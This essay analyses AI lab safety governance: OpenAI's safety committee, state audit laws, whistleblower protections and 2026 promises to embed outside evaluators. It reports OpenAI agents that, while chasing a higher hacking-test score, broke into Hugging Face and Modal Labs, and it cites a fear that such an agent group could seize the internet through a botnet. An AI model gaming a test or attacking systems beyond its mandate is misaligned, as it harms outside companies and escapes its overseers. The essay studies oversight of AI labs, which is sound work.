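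A third case is disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Both sides agree that different senior people now lead the work on biological risks and on cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

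TNW gives a fair argument for spreading the work out. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch a problem sooner. But then no single team has the whole picture, which could matter to the Safety and Security Committee because its members depend on the company to assemble the evidence. A risk that involves both biology and hacking, for example, might reach them as two separate and less worrying reports.

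### What the committee has done since

OpenAI has kept the committee, despite doubts that it would. In February 2025, ahead of the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) repeated that the committee could delay a release. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main set of rules for dangerous AI abilities, set out a process in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees the result. Management therefore makes the first decision, and the directors have to step in if they disagree.

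OpenAI's later restructuring made the committee's authority more secure. In 2024 that authority had rested on an announcement that the board could have reversed. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's commercial company, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, according to Not For Private Gain. The agreements behind the restructuring also require the company to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. OpenAI has since added a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, so less of its safety governance is now voluntary.

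It is much harder to find out how the committee has used its powers. OpenAI disclosed in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the launch criteria and safety evaluations for o1, a model the company had just released in preview. There is no public record of the committee delaying a release, then or since. Management may have brought it only models that were ready, the committee may have settled its objections in private, or it may never have seriously used its power.

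The best opportunity to find out came in early August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra at the start of September with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The committee has the final say over such releases, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting. But TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra's development. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's security incidents by 11 September.

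That week Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee a member who can question the company's technical evidence and has said publicly that he is worried. He also writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does badly by that standard, because outsiders can verify its membership and powers but hardly anything about how it uses those powers.

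## Have former employees won legal requirements for outside oversight?

From August 2024, former lab staff asked lawmakers for outside checks that a company could not cancel, which OpenAI's own reforms had not provided. Two years later, one American state, Illinois, has a law requiring the largest labs to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. No American law appears to require outsiders to test a model before its release.

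### What the insiders asked the Senate for

On 17 September 2024, the day after OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer on its safety committee, a Senate subcommittee heard from four people who had worked for AI companies or helped govern them.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "right to warn" letter, made the broadest request for outside testing. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called for "requirements for third-party testing, both before and after deployment", with shared results and an independent oversight organisation. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour and might miss dangerous abilities in later models. He also said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen GPT-4, which supports auditing the company as well as testing its models.

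Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who tried to remove Altman, asked Congress in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) to support "a rigorous 3rd-party audit ecosystem", for example by requiring audits of some AI systems and creating a federal authority to license auditors. Without audits, she argued, lawmakers have to rely on what companies say about themselves. She saw auditors as a compromise between secrecy and full publication.

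Senator Josh Hawley read Toner a statement Altman had made to the subcommittee, that OpenAI used outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing a system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the question was how much was enough and who decided (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). A law that merely required "independent audits" might therefore have changed nothing at OpenAI.

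Toner also said that people at several companies had told her something like "Please give us guardrails that we can point to that are external". If her account is accurate, some current employees wanted outside rules to help them resist pressure to launch quickly.

The other two witnesses had different priorities. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, wanted companies to be liable for their AI products and to put hard-to-remove labels on AI-generated content. He also endorsed a framework by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal that included an independent oversight body. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, asked for research funding, mandatory documentation and more support for whistleblowers. Only Saunders and Toner specifically asked for outside tests or audits of the labs.

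### The letters on California's SB 1047

California's legislature had by then passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which contained much of what Saunders and Toner wanted. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2026, their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and report any breach of the bill's safety rules. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

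Those safety rules barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An auditor might therefore have had to judge whether a lab had followed its own procedures and whether its precautions were good enough.

The bill also addressed one of the main complaints in the "right to warn" letter, that ordinary whistleblower law covers only illegal conduct. Staff could have told state officials about an unreasonable risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The protection would also have applied to contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed critical risks, which probably included many outside evaluators.

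The letter had reached the legislators, since a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, opens by quoting it. But the letter could not have prompted the bill, which the state senate had passed in May, before the letter appeared.

In August OpenAI publicly opposed the bill. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders. They argued that OpenAI and its rivals had already promised most of what the bill required, and that the bill would make them show the public that they were keeping those promises. They praised its rules on publishing safety plans, protecting whistleblowers and punishing companies that mislead the public, but did not mention the audits.

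According to TechCrunch's *Disappointed but not surprised* (2024), OpenAI said that the two men had misrepresented its position and that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and got several of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

A larger group of current and former lab employees, around 120 according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), backed the bill on 9 September. They included Jan Leike, Geoffrey Hinton and xAI's head of legal. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 and cites a newspaper's finding that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 were opposing their own employers'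 lobbying, which is much riskier than criticising a former employer.

Their statement says that companies can feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and should add reasonable safeguards, which describes labs testing their own models. Both letters are good evidence that some staff wanted binding rules, but weak evidence that they cared about outside audits in particular.

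### The veto, and a successor without audits

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not object specifically to audits.

Newsom then convened an expert group, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. In July 2025, the bill still included annual third-party audits, though only from 2030, according to an analysis by the same Assembly committee. Legislators removed the audits about a month before Newsom signed the bill. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Another cut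 the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The legislators also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. SB 53 therefore does not protect an outside evaluator who is under a confidentiality agreement and tells the attorney general that a lab is hiding a dangerous test result, though SB 1047 probably would have.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A lab that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

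SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. A researcher on a lab's bioweapons team could use these protections if she reasonably believed that shortened tests had created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer on another team who overheard that the tests had been shortened would have to rely on older laws.

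Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) notes that, without audits, catching a lab that breaks its own framework would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. SB 53 gave staff some whistleblower protection but dropped the outside audits that would have made their reports less essential.

The labs were divided again over SB 53. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, called the company's stated concern for harmonious rules "very disingenuous". Transformer quotes a private post by an OpenAI employee who was worried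 about the company's message and "concerned that Miles is concerned". The post is from only one employee, but it suggests that a respected former colleague can still influence opinion inside a lab.

### Illinois keeps the audit

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, in its RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement, under which developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalties for skipping the audit are very small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million the first time and $3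 million after that.

Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version one chamber had passed, gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. To protect its secrets, the lab can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

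Much of this text closely follows SB 1047. Both bills require an assessment of internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and the lead auditor's signature. They also require the lab to keep the full report until five years after the model leaves service. The Illinois drafters almost certainly borrowed from the Californian bill, so the employees who supported SB 1047 backed an early version of an audit clause that later became law.

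It is unclear whether former lab employees caused the Illinois bill to pass. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026) reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, but it does not credit former lab employees. The labs' change of position may have mattered more. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, joined Anthropic in testifying for the Illinois bill, as WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports.

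The Illinois audit is also easier for a lab to accept. The NYU centre points out that it checks whether a lab has followed its own published framework, without judging whether the safeguards are adequate. If a lab says in its framework only that it "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has almost nothing to check. SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have given an auditor a standard that the lab had not written.

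Other technology companies thought even this audit was premature. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association, told legislators in her *Opposition Testimony* (Bos, 2026) that it created "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, said that no company in the United States had accreditation to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). Daniel Didech, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. The lack of accreditation is a problem, but the opponents' case is weaker because labs and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

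Other governments are preparing for audits without yet requiring them. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", that would make large developers hire auditors licensed and overseen by the federal government. The bill is very close to what Toner requested, but two members of Congress have only released it for discussion. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that, according to CIO Dive, create a register of AI auditors and set out how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law.

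Even sponsors of the state laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the labs to agree among themselves on how to pace development, with third parties able to verify it.

### A lawsuit and a federal bill

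In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which challenged its conversion from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that OpenAI had used that structure to recruit people like them. They asked for stronger control by the nonprofit's board but did not ask for outside testing.

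The following month OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The brief may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI had also been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with about 26% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026).

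The court did not decide whether the former employees were right. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026).

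Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would bar companies from punishing staff who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to the public, including dangers that don't violate any law. Its supporters cite the "right to warn" letter as evidence that staff are afraid to speak up. Congress does not appear to have passed the act, and even if it did, outsiders would not gain the right to examine a lab.

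### Brundage tries to build the auditors

After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded AVERI and led the January 2026 auditing paper, which sets out four levels of assurance, from limited checks to continuous inspection. He and his colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Levels 3 and 4 still need research before anyone can carry them out.

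Much of the paper is about keeping auditors honest. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to labs and that people wait before moving between jobs at labs and auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a lenient auditor. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, so a lab could not keep citing an audit of a model it had since retrained.

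The paper's eight recommendations include accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit to supervise them, similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It also recommends legal protection for good-faith auditing, independent reviews of audit quality, and research and trials to make the higher levels possible. To create demand, Brundage and colleagues want governments to buy AI from audited labs and to insist that frontier companies have insurance against AI-related risks. None of the eight recommendations calls for a general law requiring audits.

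The Illinois auditor would have more access than level 1 normally involves but would answer a narrower question. The law also lets a lab choose and pay its own auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want to find alternatives to that arrangement. The law may still give AVERI and similar groups a role. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project told WIRED, in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026), that labs could hire one of the Big Four accounting firms, or perhaps METR, Transluce or AVERI.

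### What they asked for and what became law

| Request | Who made it | American law by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models before and after release | Saunders | Not required; California makes large labs disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Sharing of outside test results | Saunders | Illinois labs must publish redacted audit reports from 2028 |
| Mandatory audits of some AI systems | Toner | Illinois requires yearly audits of compliance from 2028 |
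| Federal licensing of auditors | Toner | Draft bill only; California is creating a state register |
| Independent oversight body | Saunders, Harris | None with general authority over frontier labs |
| Legal protection for staff who report serious risks | Saunders, Toner, Mitchell | State protection in California and Illinois, mainly for staff who work on safety risks; federal bill pending |

Legal protection for employees who report risks has advanced further than requirements for outside examination. California's legislators gave up the audits first, probably because an audit costs a lab money every year and exposes its records even when nobody has complained, while whistleblower rules cost little until somebody uses them.

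### Should lawmakers trust people who have left?

Critics can fairly say that former employees who campaign are unrepresentative. People who resign in protest are more worried than those who stay, and the same names recur. Four of the seven people who signed the "right to warn" letter by name also joined the court brief. The 37 signatories at companies opposing SB 1047 were a tiny fraction of those companies' staff. But silence at work is a poor measure of opinion when people could lose their jobs for speaking. The auditing paper also attracted people from outside this group, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, although not all its authors endorsed every claim.

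Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, more than two years before Illinois passed its law, so his account of its security may not describe the company today. That is a poor reason to reject audits, because a current audit would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problems he described.

The charge of self-interest is strongest against people who now work in auditing. Brundage runs an institute that would gain influence if audits became compulsory, and his co-authors on the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work. Anthropic employees who backed SB 1047 might have expected it to burden rivals more than their own company. Hawley told the Senate witnesses that company executives always seemed to have a significant financial interest in what they said, and that the witnesses had less reason to paint a rosy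 picture. He was right about the executives, but wanting to be proved right or to build a new profession is also an interest. The best protection is rules that do not depend on the advocates' good faith. The Illinois law partly provides this by banning financial stakes between labs and auditors, but it lets the lab choose its auditor.

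## Did staff pressure produce the 2026 promises to admit outside evaluators?

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although no law required it. Four days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned and accused both labs of acting irresponsibly. His resignation probably affected the timing of the promises, but a security failure at OpenAI in July better explains their content. Anthropic had also already tried the arrangement on a small scale in March.

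| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | A METR employee spends three weeks inside Anthropic |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked other companies |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agrees with him |
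| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman matches him |
| 13 September | Amodei tells CNN that he mostly agrees with Coxon |
| November | OpenAI announces its first agreements with evaluators; Amodei proposes legislation |

### A petition that the chief executive signed

OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face in July and also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He also told a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for more capable models.

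A week after the disclosure, employees of several labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that, because of "intense competitive pressure", no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They were not asking for an immediate slowdown, but wanted these tools ready in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

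*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a breakdown by company from the first evening: 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the "right to warn" letter two years earlier, also signed the petition.

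More people signed this petition than any earlier safety letter by frontier lab staff, but it put very little pressure on their employers. Amodei signed it, along with several other Anthropic co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Signing it therefore took much less courage than signing a statement against the company's lobbying, as 37 employees had done over SB 1047.

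The signatories also addressed their request to Washington and did not mention outside evaluators. A few went further in personal comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more openness about how labs train their most advanced models and use them internally. Both comments are closer to the September promises than the petition is, but each is one person's view.

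### Coxon resigns and his colleagues agree

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios interview.

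Losing Coxon's work cannot have hurt Anthropic much, since he had reportedly joined only that July, and he left before any of his shares had vested. His influence came from publicity. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), reports that his first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had reached about 6 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million.

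paddo attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues, who agreed with him in public. The day after his announcement Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two members of the safety staff said the labs should slow down.

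Their agreement surely helped the story spread, since a company can dismiss one unhappy employee more easily than its own head of alignment science. But Coxon also had help from the Wall Street Journal, which quoted him in an exclusive article published 18 minutes before he posted. And after a summer of reports about runaway AI agents, the public had more reason to take his warning seriously than when Sharma left.

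Much less is public about the reaction inside Anthropic. There appears to be no public account of what staff said to management that week, or of anyone threatening to leave as Coxon had. In a statement, the company called its safeguards some of the strongest in the industry, and Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Anthropic's leaders had colleagues who shared Coxon's fears, but as far as outsiders can tell, those colleagues did not revolt.

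### What the two chief executives promised

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and set out three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone and immediately, by giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable organisation and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The other two steps were for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

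Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would stay permanently, see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control. They would also get desks, badges and company laptops.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He praised the idea of giving outsiders this much access and said OpenAI would do the same, with details to follow. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment for his company.

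Altman's pledge was much vaguer than Amodei's. He did not repeat the promises about permanence or editorial control, although "the same" could include them. Almost a week later, neither company had told TechCrunch which evaluators it would admit, when they would start or what they could publish, though TechCrunch had asked repeatedly, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of its report.

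### How much of this did the resignation cause?

Coxon's supporters have a reasonable argument based on the dates. Amodei did not promise embedded evaluators in the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation, but did so four days after Coxon quit. If the incident had been enough on its own, Amodei could have acted in July or August.

Amodei may have been waiting for better evidence, though. His description of the incident relies on METR's investigation, which came out on 26 August, less than three weeks before his essay. METR's pilot in March had also already shown that an outsider could work on Anthropic's internal systems. Four days is a short time to devise a three-step plan for the whole industry and get a company to commit to part of it. The date Amodei began writing is not public, but some of this work was probably under way before Coxon resigned.

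Anthropic did not, however, name its evaluators or say when they would arrive, as a company that had been planning the announcement for months might have been able to do. The omission is consistent with Amodei bringing the promise forward during a terrible week for the company's reputation, but also with ordinary caution about unfinished contracts.

The promise fits the Hugging Face incident better than it fits Coxon's demands. Coxon suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI models, and he objected to a private company making such decisions. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he left Anthropic in charge of its own pace. But evaluators who can examine training would help with dangers that arise long before a model is finished, as one did at OpenAI. They might also notice a lab cutting corners, so the promise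 did answer part of Coxon's complaint.

Amodei's stated reasons point to the incident as well. He opened his essay by saying he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had acted together like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that every frontier lab should behave as if the incident had happened to it. He linked to the petition and used its title to name his goal, which suggests that he got from it useful language and a sense of how many people in the industry might support him.

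He had a separate argument for bringing in outsiders. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reads this line as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Advocates of auditing had been describing this conflict of interest for years, and it would have existed even if Coxon had stayed.

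The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." That is weak evidence that Coxon influenced him. Amodei risked little by agreeing with a critic whom millions of people had just read, and he did not say that the resignation had changed his plans. He also had a reason to play down any influence it had, since acknowledging it might lead other employees to expect the same result from quitting. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, which would mean those discussions began before Coxon's announcement.

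Earlier resignations suggest that a public departure is not enough to open a lab to outsiders. After Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, the company set up a committee made up mostly of its own managers. Sharma left Anthropic seven months before Coxon, and Amodei made no comparable promise. METR's pilot began the month after Sharma left, but nothing public connects it to his departure, and the vetting and contracts probably started earlier. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left around the start of October 2026, but his case is less useful as a comparison because Altman had already made his pledge.

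Sharma's resignation is the best comparison because it came from the same company in the same year. By September, however, OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies in the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees had signed the petition, and senior colleagues were willing to back a departing researcher in public. We can't tell from one case which of these changes mattered most. The evidence is strongest for the Hugging Face incident, because Amodei cited it, the remedy he chose fits it, and it probably contributed to the other two changes.

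Comparing the labs slightly strengthens the case that staff pressure mattered. In the count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the petition, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, though these percentages are rough because they use employee numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic made its promise first, OpenAI followed, and Constantin reports no matching promise from Google that day. But Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive worries about it too, so he might have made the promise even if none of his staff had signed.

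### Washington, the share sale and a competitive rival

Public alarm, often given as an alternative explanation, is hard to separate from staff pressure in this case because Coxon and the colleagues who backed him caused much of the alarm. If Amodei was responding to frightened readers or politicians, employees influenced him indirectly, much as OpenAI's former staff had influenced the company through the press and the Senate in 2024. Employees who could not have forced management to negotiate may still have made it harder for it to stay silent.

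As in 2024, the labs may have hoped to avoid stricter rules. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development, though he had begun before Coxon resigned. Altman had already discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials in July.

That explanation doesn't quite fit Amodei, because he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other frontier labs. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver from Washington so that competitors could discuss slowing down, since agreeing to do so may break antitrust law. Officials would find it easier to approve an agreement between rivals if independent people could check what the rivals were doing, and Amodei called embedding the key step for verifying any commitment to a slower pace. Wanting the waiver is a plausible reason for his promise that has little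 to do with staff.

The coming share sale is harder to interpret. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly told investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. It would have benefited from a reassuring answer to the charge that it was gambling with people's lives. But evaluators with the right to publish could also embarrass it soon after its shares began trading, and a call to slow the industry down is unlikely to attract investors. The sale may have made a response to Coxon more urgent, but it doesn't explain why Amodei chose this one.

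Competition with Anthropic is the simplest explanation for OpenAI's promise. Altman agreed with Amodei by name and promised the same thing within hours. OpenAI had caused the July incident, so accepting less scrutiny than its rival would have looked bad.

Competition for researchers may have contributed to the promises. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

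This is an unusually direct account of how the talent market could spread outside scrutiny, but Amodei was describing his own company's influence and gave no named examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other labs about how much it matters to recruits. Altman also replied too quickly for any candidate to have turned OpenAI down over embedded evaluators, so at most he anticipated that some would.

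The evidence suggests that Coxon and his colleagues hastened Anthropic's promise, perhaps by a few weeks. Amodei might otherwise have settled for something weaker, but no public evidence shows this. OpenAI's promise depended mainly on Anthropic's, so the staff had only an indirect effect on it.

### Can a voluntary promise bind a lab?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing manifestos by technology executives, objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei may be sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares. If Amodei is right about the incentives, it makes little sense to rely on the company with the most to gain from them. Karpf thinks companies do what is profitable, so the way to change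 their behaviour is regulation that changes what is profitable.

paddo makes a similar criticism, that Anthropic would still decide its own pace and merely invite evaluators to watch. The evaluators whom TechCrunch interviewed generally welcomed the offer, but they wanted clear terms, ideally backed by law. Without those, they could not know whether they would be independent watchdogs or contractors working on the labs' terms. An evaluator who can publish but not compel may still embarrass a lab, which is worth something. The lab could respond by ending the arrangement, and it would face no legal penalty for breaking its September promise.

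In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of partners in November but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it presented the agreements. It said they met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a later document that recommended similar steps across the industry. Altman had given so few details that OpenAI could largely decide for itself what counted as keeping his promise.

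Amodei responded in his November essay by proposing to put the promise into law. He named five principles for federal legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself entirely without people, and broader measures to pace the industry. The proposals on testing and auditing resemble what Saunders and Toner asked the Senate for in 2024. A legal duty to admit embedded evaluators would go beyond the Illinois law, which requires only a yearly audit.

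Amodei also tried to stop such a law from weakening existing protections. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says a federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that labs should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, strongly agrees with him on both points.

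This is a good answer to Karpf in principle, since it would take the decision away from the labs, but Congress may take years to act, or never act. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Voluntary access is therefore useful in the meantime, even if Karpf is right that it should not be permanent.

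Anthropic's own lobbying is another reason for caution. A draft bill by the company had leaked by October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei's November position was much friendlier to the states. If a federal bill advances, Anthropic's position in the negotiations will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

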